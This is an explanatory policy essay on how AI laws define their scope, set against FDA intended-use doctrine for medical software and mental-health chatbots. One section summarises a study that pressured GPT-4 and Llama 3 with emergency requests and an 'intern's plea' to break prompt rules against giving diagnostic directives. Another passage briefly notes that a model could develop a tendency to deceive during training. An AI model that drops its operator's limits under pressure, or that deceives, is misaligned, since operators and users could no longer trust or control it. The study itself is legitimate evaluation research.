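# Regulating AI by role or by capability: companion chatbots, AI therapists and frontier models

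## How a law decides which AI systems it covers

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use a role-based definition, which covers a chatbot because of its role for the user, such as companion or therapist. Others use a capability-based definition, which covers the model inside the chatbot because of how powerful that model is in general. Legislators usually estimate that power from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A general assistant such as ChatGPT, which people use for homework, coding and personal conversations, can fall under both definitions.

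California enacted one AI law based on capability and one based on role within two weeks in 2025. SB 53, of 29 September, concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and the companies that train them. SB 243, of 13 October, concerns companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting personal relationship. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the text, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) define AI in almost the same words. That definition is broad enough to cover a spam filter, and the narrower terms that follow it separate the two laws. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, likewise reports in its handbook on legal definitions of AI that accompanying terms such as "developer" or "high-risk system" often determine who has to comply.

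### Coverage comes before duties

A law's scope of application determines which systems it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. In SB 243, section 22601 defines the "what" and the "whom", and the main duties start in section 22602. An operator must tell users that the bot is artificial if a reasonable person could take it for a human. It must also keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and, every three hours, remind users it knows are minors to take a break. A company whose product falls outside section 22601 has none of these duties, even if users become attached to the product.

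Whom a law binds matters as much as which systems it covers. SB 243 binds the operator, the person who makes the chatbot platform available to users in California, while SB 53 binds the developer, the company that trains the model. The operator and the developer are often different companies, but sometimes one company is both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs it.

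Small differences in a law's coverage test now matter to many companies. By August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed sixteen enacted chatbot laws in fifteen US states, and the states had not settled on a common definition.

### The tests on offer

*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the chatbot bills of early 2026 into eleven groups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds other criteria for models, including development cost, benchmark results and the number of commercial users. Apart from differences in drafting, most of these approaches can be reduced to seven tests.

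| What the test turns on | Example |
|---|---|
| The maker's stated purpose | The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, reaches bots that a company designs or markets to simulate companionship |
| The product's behaviour | New York's law reaches bots that remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue |
| The ability to meet social needs | California's SB 243 reaches bots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" |
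| Training compute | California's SB 53 reaches general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Measured capability | A law could reach models that score above a set level at finding software vulnerabilities |
| Number of users | Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083, both bills, included a threshold of 1 million monthly active users |
| Size of the company | SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

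The purpose test has the longest record, because medical device regulators have classified software by its intended use for years. Tests based on users or company size also have precedents outside AI. Aspen Digital notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act singles out platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users.

Statutes combine these tests. New York's law, which counts as the model of a behaviour test, also considers purpose twice. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate" a relationship by means of the three behaviours, and exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. SB 53 applies its compute test and then its revenue test.

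*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover companies rather than individual models. It would apply, for instance, to firms that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, on the ground that the firms at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. This test is sensible for the risks the paper addresses, but it would be nearly useless for companion chatbots, since a start-up with a dozen employees can run one.

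### Two meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" causes confusion here. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of state bills by a US policy group, labels California's SB 243 "capability-based", New York's law "behavior-based" and the GUARD Act "intent-based". The label fits the wording of SB 243, which tests whether a bot is *capable* of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship, however the company advertises it. But this capability is social, and a modest model with a warm manner and a memory has it.

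People who work on frontier models use "capability" differently, to mean how much a model can do across all tasks, including writing malicious code or explaining how to culture a pathogen. A cheap companion app can meet SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot even if it runs on a model far below the threshold in SB 53. A frontier model that a bank uses only for internal research is over the SB 53 threshold, but an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of product from a definition it would otherwise meet) keeps that use out of SB 243. SB 243 is therefore a role-based law, even though its definition refers to capability, because the capability in question is the ability to play a particular role.

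Most frontier laws use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability instead of measuring what the model can do. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives three reasons for accepting this proxy: within a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability, regulators can define and verify it fairly easily, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. A law could instead measure dangerous abilities directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the model under the law.

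### From model to product

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface through which inputs and outputs pass. Users always talk to a system, and a company can shape the product at several points between the model and that system.

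A *base model* is a language model that has finished only the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict missing words across a vast amount of text. It isn't trained for any particular task. A *fine-tuned model* is a base model trained further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it answers in a certain manner or does a certain task better. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) stress in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the people who fine-tune a model need not know how the original developer built it, and the developer need not know what they are doing with it. A *system prompt* is a standing text that the operator places ahead of every conversation, without changing the parameters. It might contain an instruction such as to help customers with their broadband, or to speak as Mia, who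 is fond of the user and likes to hear about the user's day.

A page of instructions can be most of the difference between a customer-service chatbot and a companion chatbot. A Chinese court had to consider this when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the app's maker rather than the underlying model because it found that components the maker had added had elicited the material.

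A system's general capability also depends partly on things outside the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that rules aimed at models become less effective as more progress comes from improvements outside the base model. Software that lets a model use tools, or lets many copies work together, can make the whole system more capable without changing the recorded training compute.

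### Covering too much and too little

Schuett takes the terms "over-inclusive" and "under-inclusive" from the literature on regulation. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation, given the law's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. A definition can easily be both. Schuett then assesses definitions based on a system's application ("what it is used for") and on its capabilities ("what it can do"). Schuett finds that definitions based on application avoid over-inclusion but are under-inclusive. Those based on capabilities are both, though they do well on precision. Schuett's example is the ability to manipulate physical objects, which would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots.

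Application was rated a good criterion for deciding which systems a law covers, but it now works less well. It suits a system with one application, such as a face-recognition camera, whereas a general assistant's application depends on what each user does with it. Future of Privacy Forum warns that a test of conversational ability may cover general assistants, tutoring tools and wellness apps for which companionship is a secondary use. Legislators respond with exclusions, but these have the same problem. SB 243 exempts a bot "used only for customer service" (among other business uses), which leaves unclear whether an airline's bot is still exempt if it also chats with a passenger about their divorce. Many bills do not say whether a product's main purpose should determine if it is covered.

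Rules aimed at the model can fit poorly with risks that depend on how it is used. Wang and colleagues observe that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code, and that each use raises different worries: unsuitable content in the stories, invented citations or leaked client secrets in the legal work, and security holes in the code. Technical facts about the model, such as its size and training compute, are the same across these uses and are little help in predicting any of these problems. Wang and colleagues argue that a compute threshold is under-inclusive because it misses a misinformation bot that needs little computing power, and over-inclusive because it could catch climate models. The climate example is weak against SB 53, which covers only models designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

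Companies can also exploit gaps in a law's definitions. Wang and colleagues cite the European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and got commercially desirable traits outside the rules. Definitional evasion, which means staying outside a law while the product's use stays much the same, is easier for a chatbot company, which may only need to change a label or rewrite an app-store page.

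### Four products to test the laws on

Four invented products show where the definitions pull apart.

The first is a **companion app on a small model**. Its operator has fine-tuned a cheap model, written a persona into the system prompt and added memory. SB 243 clearly covers the app, but the model is too small for SB 53 to apply.

The next example is a **mental-health app sold as "wellness"**, which is advertised for stress and sleep but used by people with depression. Under a test of stated purpose, whether the law covers the app depends almost entirely on its advertising. US device regulation largely exempts general wellness products, a category of low-risk products for healthy living. Under a behaviour test, coverage would depend on the app's conversations with users.

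SB 53 covers the frontier model behind a **general assistant with memory** if the model's training compute exceeds the law's threshold. It is harder to say whether SB 243 covers the assistant, because it remembers its users and some of them confide in it, but it isn't marketed as a friend. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) expected continuing uncertainty for general-purpose products like this.

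The last case is an **open-weight model that a user runs privately as a companion**. The user has downloaded the developer's published parameters to a home computer and written a persona. The role is the same as in the companion app, but it is hard to say who the operator would be, since nobody else is running a platform. A model small enough to run at home is also probably below the SB 53 threshold.

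### The case for each approach

A law that covers AI systems by role can target the uses where harm occurs. The Future of Privacy Forum counted thirteen lawsuits over chatbots by early 2026, most of them from parents whose children had harmed themselves, or tried to, after talking with one. The complaints concern the relationship between user and chatbot, including emotional dependence, human-like design and missing safeguards for minors. Knowing how much compute was used to train the models would not have helped anyone foresee these harms. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that testing a model apart from its use cannot reveal concrete harms, because they depend on who uses it, for what, and in what setting. Role-based laws can also set duties that suit a particular use, such as requiring a companion app to remind users to take a break, which would make no sense in a tool that checks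 invoices.

A law based on capability covers models according to what they could do in any role. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that could cause such an incident by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon could give that help as a tutor, a coding tool or a companion, so a legislature listing the dangerous roles would have to include every role. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some of the worst properties, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training, and that users could do little to detect them later. A developer may also use a powerful model inside the company before releasing it. A role-based law would not cover the model then, because it has no public role, but SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

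These arguments concern different harms, so one can accept both. Wang and colleagues favour regulating by use, but allow technical thresholds as a last resort if regulating by use is impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. Help with biological weapons arguably meets all three conditions. Emotional dependence on a chatbot does not meet the first, because a legislature can regulate companionship directly, provided it can define the term.

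## Medical device software: classification by intended use

Medical device law sorted products by their role long before chatbots existed. A kitchen thermometer and a fever thermometer may contain the same sensor, but only the fever thermometer is a medical device, because its maker sells it for detecting illness. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this principle to software. The agency issued its first regulation on determining intended use in 1952 and, by its own account in the Federal Register (2021), has made only minor amendments since.

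Companies care about the classification because a device maker may have to register with the FDA, run a quality system and report injuries. Many devices also need FDA review before sale. The most common route, called a 510(k) after its section of the statute, requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires much more evidence.

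### From the statute to the product

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document, quotes the statutory definition. An article is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or any function of the body. The definition then leaves out certain software functions, which Congress listed in 2016. For a piece of software, the analysis has four steps:

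1. Does the maker intend the software for one of these medical purposes? If not, it isn't a device.
2. If so, does one of the 2016 exclusions remove it from the definition?
3. If it is still a device, has the FDA announced that it will not enforce the rules against products of this kind?
4. If the rules do apply, which risk class does the device belong to, and what review does that class require?

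The FDA asks these questions about each software function separately, so one app can contain a regulated function alongside an unregulated one.

### What counts as evidence of intent

21 CFR 801.4 governs the first step. Its current text, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA therefore infers intent from outward evidence and need not prove what anyone at the company privately intended. It can consider the product's design or composition, the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and what the company claims on labels, in advertisements or in conversation.

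Some companies and trade groups have long wanted only promotional claims to count as evidence of intended use. The FDA rejected this when it amended the regulation in 2021, arguing that a seller could then escape regulation by omitting the claim or printing a false one. It also cited four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority in that case had left the question open.

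Many of the court cases behind the FDA's position concern drugs. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana labelled as incense and "not for human consumption", and a jury convicted the defendants of distributing misbranded drugs because they knew what their customers did with it. In another case, the sellers allegedly offered unlabelled balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert. The judge remarked that the missing label might strengthen the government's case, since buyers could tell from the setting what the balloons were for. In a device case, a manufacturer denied that its latex gloves were for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and the gloves counted as devices.

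The FDA's examples for devices are subtler. One is a name such as "CardioCalm", which suggests an effect on the heart. Another is an ultrasound device sold as a massager, although ultrasound doesn't physically massage tissue. The FDA treats such facts as relevant but not necessarily decisive.

Software has no active ingredient that a laboratory could detect, so its design is harder to use as evidence of intended use. In its Federal Register rule, the FDA contrasts synthetic drugs with honey, which a court treated as a drug only because the seller had advertised it as a cure for many diseases. The FDA explains that claims matter most when a product has no therapeutic or physiological effect of its own. A program that only produces text is arguably closer to honey than to a synthetic drug. If its maker avoids medical claims, the best remaining evidence is usually what the program outputs and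 how it presents that output to the user.

### When the maker knows about another use

A company may advertise one use for a product while knowing that customers have found another. Until 2021, as FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* recounts, the regulation required a manufacturer who knew of a different use to provide labelling for it. This worried manufacturers because it seemed to make them responsible for whatever doctors did with their products. The FDA proposed removing the requirement in 2015, issued a version of the change in 2017 that never took effect, and removed it in 2021.

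Under the amended text, a firm is not considered to intend an unapproved new use of its device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way. The word "solely" means the FDA can still consider that knowledge together with other evidence. The protection also mentions only use by health care providers and covers only products already lawfully on the market for at least one medical use.

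Suppose a company sells a wellness app for stress and learns that many customers use it to manage depression. The FDA's protection for makers who merely know of an unapproved use doesn't cover this company, because the app has no authorised medical use and the customers aren't health care providers. The regulation also lists a product's use for an unadvertised purpose, with the maker's knowledge, as possible evidence of intent. It is less clear whether knowledge alone would be enough against the company, since the FDA judges each case on all its facts. Chatbot operators are particularly exposed because they can study their users' conversations, and so can know far more about actual use than a stent maker can.

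### The wellness exclusion

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", if it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease.

Under its own wider policy of enforcement discretion, the FDA does not examine low-risk general wellness products to determine whether they are devices, and does not enforce the device rules against them if they are. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the statute itself excludes software with a pure wellness purpose, while non-software wellness products depend on the agency's discretion. The FDA can withdraw that discretion itself, whereas only Congress can repeal the statutory exclusion.

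Small differences in wording decide which claims qualify, even when the claims could describe the same app. A claim to "manage stress" qualifies. So does a claim that tracking sleep, work and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". A claim to help treat an anxiety disorder does not qualify.

A wellness product must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls, and whether the agency already regulates products of the same type. The guidance's examples of products that are not low risk are tanning lamps, implants, lasers, electrical nerve stimulation and a test that draws blood, and do not include software that gives bad advice.

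On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2019 wellness guidance. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* identifies a passage on sensors as the main addition. A product may now estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin and still count as a wellness product, if the output is only for wellness. It must not claim to replace an authorised device or guide specific medical action. If its readings look like clinical values, they must be validated, but the manufacturer's own testing can be enough.

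The product may also suggest seeing a professional when a reading is out of range, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. This is strange for the user, who learns that something may be wrong but isn't told what it might be.

The new text disqualifies products whose labelling or interface refers to specific diseases, yet a few paragraphs earlier it allows claims about living well with anxiety or type 2 diabetes. The FDA probably means the stricter rule to apply only to products that report body measurements, but the wording covers products in general. Covington also warns of ambiguities that may be hard to handle in practice.

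### Decision support for professionals

Doctors use software that flags drug interactions, suggests diagnoses or lists treatments. The Cures Act excludes such *clinical decision support* from the device definition if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
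2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients or their carers cannot meet these criteria, because Congress wrote the exclusion for recommendations to professionals. A program that ranks arthritis treatments can therefore fall outside device law if it shows the list to a doctor, but it is a device if it shows the list to the patient. The distinction exists because the exclusion depends on a doctor checking each suggestion against the guideline behind it and other knowledge of the patient, and most patients can't do this.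 The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk software for patients, but a chatbot that recommends treatment to the public can't use the decision-support exclusion, even if it cites its sources.

The FDA also considers how much time the professional has. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (*automation bias*), and the agency expects this to get worse when a decision is urgent. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion.

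The FDA's 2022 guidance on these criteria was unpopular with software makers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, accused the agency of adding conditions that were not in the statute. One dispute concerned software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* identifies the more relaxed treatment of single recommendations as one of the main changes in 2026.

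The FDA relaxed this rule without declaring such software outside the definition. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the agency says it will not enforce the device requirements. This can apply to software that recommends a particular antibiotic to a doctor based on symptoms and recent hospital stays, or software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still regulates the heart software if it predicts a heart event within the next 24 hours.

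### Grading risk: the international matrix and EU Rule 11

Once software counts as a medical device, regulators still have to decide how strictly to treat it. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix for this. One axis grades the patient's condition, from non-serious to critical. The other grades the importance of the software's information, which may *inform* clinical management (for example, by adding to what a doctor considers), *drive* it (by guiding the next test or treatment), or serve to *treat or diagnose* directly. Together, the two grades place the software in a category from I, the lowest, to IV.

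European guidance maps the same matrix onto the EU's device classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). The table shows the international category with the EU class in brackets.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (III) | III (IIb) | II (IIa) |
| Serious | III (IIb) | II (IIa) | I (IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (IIa) | I (IIa) | I (IIa) |

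Suppose an app estimates blood pressure for medical use. High blood pressure can lead to stroke and kidney failure but usually does its damage slowly, so "serious" is a reasonable grade for the condition. If the maker offers the app as background information for a doctor's appointment, it informs management and falls in category I. If the maker offers it to pick out people who need a proper test, it drives management and falls in category II. If the maker offers it to diagnose high blood pressure by itself, it falls in category III. The algorithm could be identical in all three versions. The matrix takes the role of the information from the maker's stated purpose, so a company can influence the risk grade through its wording.

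The FDA's decision-support guidance refers readers to the matrix, but the matrix does not set a device's legal class in the United States. Europe made similar distinctions binding through Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Under the previous directive, most stand-alone software was in class I, where manufacturers generally certify their own products. Rule 11 puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa or higher. Other software stays in class I.

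Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or higher need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. This was a large change for small software firms, which had to find an assessor as well as prepare more evidence. There were not enough assessors. When the European Commission proposed longer deadlines in January 2023, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. The EU then extended the deadline for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, provided they met certain conditions.

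Those numbers include everything from hip implants to apps, so they are evidence of an overloaded system but do not isolate the burden of Rule 11. The table shows more clearly how few distinctions the rule makes. Six of the nine combinations fall in international categories I or II, and the EU puts all six in class IIa, including software that only informs decisions about a non-serious condition. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation and placing some software in lower classes.

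### WHOOP and the blood-pressure feature

WHOOP sells a screenless fitness band. In 2025 it offered Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff, and the software then estimates blood pressure from heart rate, heart-rate variability and blood-flow patterns during sleep. WHOOP called the feature a wellness feature and had not sought FDA authorisation for it.

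The FDA disagreed and, after two meetings with the company, sent a warning letter on 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). WHOOP had argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the wellness exclusion covered it. The FDA replied that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker writes next to it. It pointed out that the feature displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range, and that the agency had cleared other blood-pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosis. In the agency's view, disclaimers could not outweigh this evidence, and some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

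The FDA also argued that estimating blood pressure was not a low-risk function, even if the purpose were wellness, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure. That person might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go without treatment.

WHOOP's website had listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights", which weakened the company's argument that its product isn't medical. But the FDA's case was mainly about the feature's function, and would have applied even if the website had claimed less. In *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025), Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger called the FDA's approach aggressive, and noted that the US health secretary had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025)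 reported in August that the company would not disable the feature.

The wellness guidance of January 2026 then undercut most of the FDA's position. One of its examples is a wrist-worn product that assesses activity and recovery and reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, using an optical sensor for the last two. The FDA now counts such a product as low-risk general wellness, provided the blood-pressure values are validated and no claim implies medical use. This is hard to reconcile with the view that estimating blood pressure is inherently diagnostic or never low risk. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* also treats the guidance as a step back from the letter. Neither the statutory definition nor 21 CFR 801.4 changed between the letter and the guidance.

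The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. In its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), the agency cited the new guidance and changes to the product and its labelling, and wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified". The letter does not describe the changes, so it is unclear how much WHOOP gave up. The FDA also did not concede there that the feature was never a device. According to SGB Media, the feature had remained available throughout.

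The FDA mainly kept the part of its position about claims. Under the 2026 guidance, calling a wellness product "medical-grade" would still disqualify it, but showing a blood-pressure number no longer does so by itself. The requirement to validate the numbers partly addresses the worry about false reassurance, but it is much weaker than FDA review before sale because the company can do the testing itself.

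### Claims, guidance and stable functions

A company can change its claims much more easily than its product. Rewording a promise to treat anxiety as a promise to help people live well with it may move an app from device regulation into the wellness policy. The FDA's power to look at design and circumstances is meant to prevent this simple form of definitional evasion, and the agency can sometimes use a suspicious edit as evidence. In one case described in the Federal Register rule, it relied partly on an importer's pattern of deleting references to a psychoactive ingredient from its website and blog. But the FDA has to gather such evidence company by company, which is difficult with the number of apps in an app store.

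Restricting claims still gives people some protection. A company that can't advertise its product as a treatment for depression will find it harder to reach people searching for one, and is less likely to persuade them to give up a treatment that works. The restriction protects people better from false claims than from harmful products marketed with few claims.

The boundary of what counts as a medical device also needs constant revision. The FDA issued new decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the agency withdrew a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Sheppard Mullin saw a significant shift, while Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* held that the documents were not wholesale revisions. Guidance lets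 an agency respond to a new sensor without waiting for Congress, but it also lets the agency reverse itself within six months, as it did in WHOOP's case. If a state legislature defines "companion" or "therapy" in a statute but gives no agency the job of interpreting it, the state will have the same boundary disputes without guidance to settle them.

Risk classes work best for software whose function stays the same. A blood-pressure estimator always produces the same kind of output, so a regulator can assess how accurate it is and what happens when it is wrong. The FDA can leave a locked function unreviewed and require authorisation before the maker unlocks it. A general assistant is much harder to place in the matrix. In one conversation it may explain a blood test (informing), recommend a scan (driving) and tell the user what disease they have (diagnosing). Its operator can train or instruct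 it not to diagnose, but it has no separate diagnostic module to lock.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risk (FDA, 2026). *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the proposed framework as assessing devices by how independently they act and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports the idea but wants it refined. Measuring independence could suit a chatbot better than measuring the stated role of its information, because a tester can observe what the system does. The framework would apply only to products that are already devices, and intended use would still determine which products those are.

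### The case for leaving general-purpose tools alone

Defenders of intended use have a good reply to these complaints, which is that almost anything can serve a medical purpose. People photograph rashes with their phones, doctors calculate doses in spreadsheets, and patients look up symptoms in search engines. If the law covered every product capable of medical use, rather than only those intended for it, the FDA would have to regulate phones, spreadsheets and search engines. The FDA's 2021 rule quotes a comparison with cars, over which the Federal Aviation Administration has no authority unless someone intends them to fly. The recitals of the EU's regulation likewise state that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

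This is a strong argument against replacing intended use with a test of what a product can do, but a less convincing reason to ignore how people use a general assistant. Unlike a spreadsheet, an assistant answers questions about chest pain, and in doing so it may compete with a specialised product whose maker had to obtain FDA clearance. The specialised product is regulated because its maker described it honestly and narrowly. A company that offers the same help as one use among thousands is more likely to remain unregulated, which gives developers a reason to keep their descriptions broad.

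US law does not rule out treating a general assistant as a device. As evidence of intended medical use, the FDA could point to a dedicated health mode, advertising that features medical questions, or the company's knowledge of what its users ask. The 2021 protection for makers who merely know of another use would not apply to an assistant with no authorised medical use. But the statute sets no amount of medical use at which a general tool becomes a device, so the FDA has to decide case by case. Those decisions have become most pressing for language-model products for mental health.

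## Mental-health chatbots under medical device law

A language model can do much of what a therapist does in a session. It can ask about a bad week, question a gloomy interpretation and suggest an exercise, even if its maker built it to draft emails and write code. Whether the law treats a product as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for, so two products can have nearly the same conversation with a depressed user even though only one is a medical device.

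Many people use general assistants for mental health. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users had used one for mental health. It also reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. That is a better description of the agency's practice than of the law. Under the law, a product can have a medical purpose without a medical claim.

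### Models told to stay outside device law

An operator can try to keep a general model out of a regulated role with instructions in the system prompt. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether such instructions work. A version of their preprint was published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025.

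The researchers tested the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model in the prompt that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it could therefore only support a professional's judgement. They also told it not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. In each of five specialties, they first asked for preventive advice, then asked for help with an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and finally pleaded that they were "just an intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, so each percentage below is a share of 25 responses.

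| Request | GPT-4 responses that broke the rule | Llama 3 responses that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

Although Llama 3 scored zero, in one of five family-medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs it began to display device-like advice before replacing it with a refusal. The intern's plea was meant to make the models break the rule, but both followed the rule more often after the plea than after the plain emergency request.

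Some of these failures were arguably the right response. GPT-4 suggested naloxone for the overdose and adrenaline for the anaphylaxis, which bystanders are also taught to give, and a model that followed its prompt would have withheld that advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but the preprint's table lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and overdose. Aspirin isn't standard first aid for any of those, so either the table or the judgement is probably wrong.

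The percentages come from two models that their makers have long since replaced. They also concern emergencies in a doctor's office, so they are weak evidence about months of supportive conversation. Giving a device-like answer also doesn't make a model a device, because the legal definition of a device still depends on the maker's intent. The study does show that a company can sincerely instruct its model to stay outside that definition and still sell a product that gives regulated kinds of advice. The emergency answers would still fail the FDA's decision-support criteria as changed in 2026.

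Instructions can also push a general model into a medical role. OpenAI's store lets people publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. *Generative AI’s healthcare professional role creep* identified over 1,000 that offered health information or assistance in fields including psychology, and over half had a professional title in their name or description. A title like that is a claim about the GPT's purpose, so regulators could treat it as evidence of intended use. Enforcement is difficult because the person who wrote the title may be a hobbyist, while OpenAI supplies the model and the store. It would still be more manageable than the number of GPTs suggests, because the ten most popular accounted for over 300,000 of roughly 360,000 recorded conversations.

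### The call for approval

Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that chatbots built on language models require approval as medical devices when they serve medical purposes. They reasoned that a chatbot that helps to diagnose or treat patients functions as a device and should not be exempt because it is conversational. They also thought that the chatbots of the time would struggle to get approval, because they could state falsehoods fluently and their range of possible inputs and outputs was too large for a maker to verify in the usual way. Developers would have to build more accurate and controllable chatbots, then demonstrate that they were safe and effective.

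The systematic review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* notes that most general assistants have no declared medical purpose, which can keep them outside device regulation. One objection to requiring approval is therefore that the requirement is easiest to enforce against companies that already acknowledge making a medical product.

Another objection is that the approval process may not work, even if the legal argument is right. A manufacturer normally manages risk by defining a product's purpose, listing what could go wrong in that use and testing the safeguards. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds that a model's general capabilities conflict with this approach under the EU's device regulation, even after fine-tuning for one medical task. The model can still do many things outside the task. If no such product can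 pass, an approval requirement amounts to a ban, and people without a therapist lose a source of help that may be better than nothing.

Gilbert's group later placed more emphasis on making approval achievable. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) favour a pragmatic middle ground that combines a route to approval with enforcement against unsafe tools. Weissman and colleagues suggest a new authorisation for "generalized" decision support that would not tie a model to one condition, but they concede that nobody knows how best to assess a system with such broad uses.

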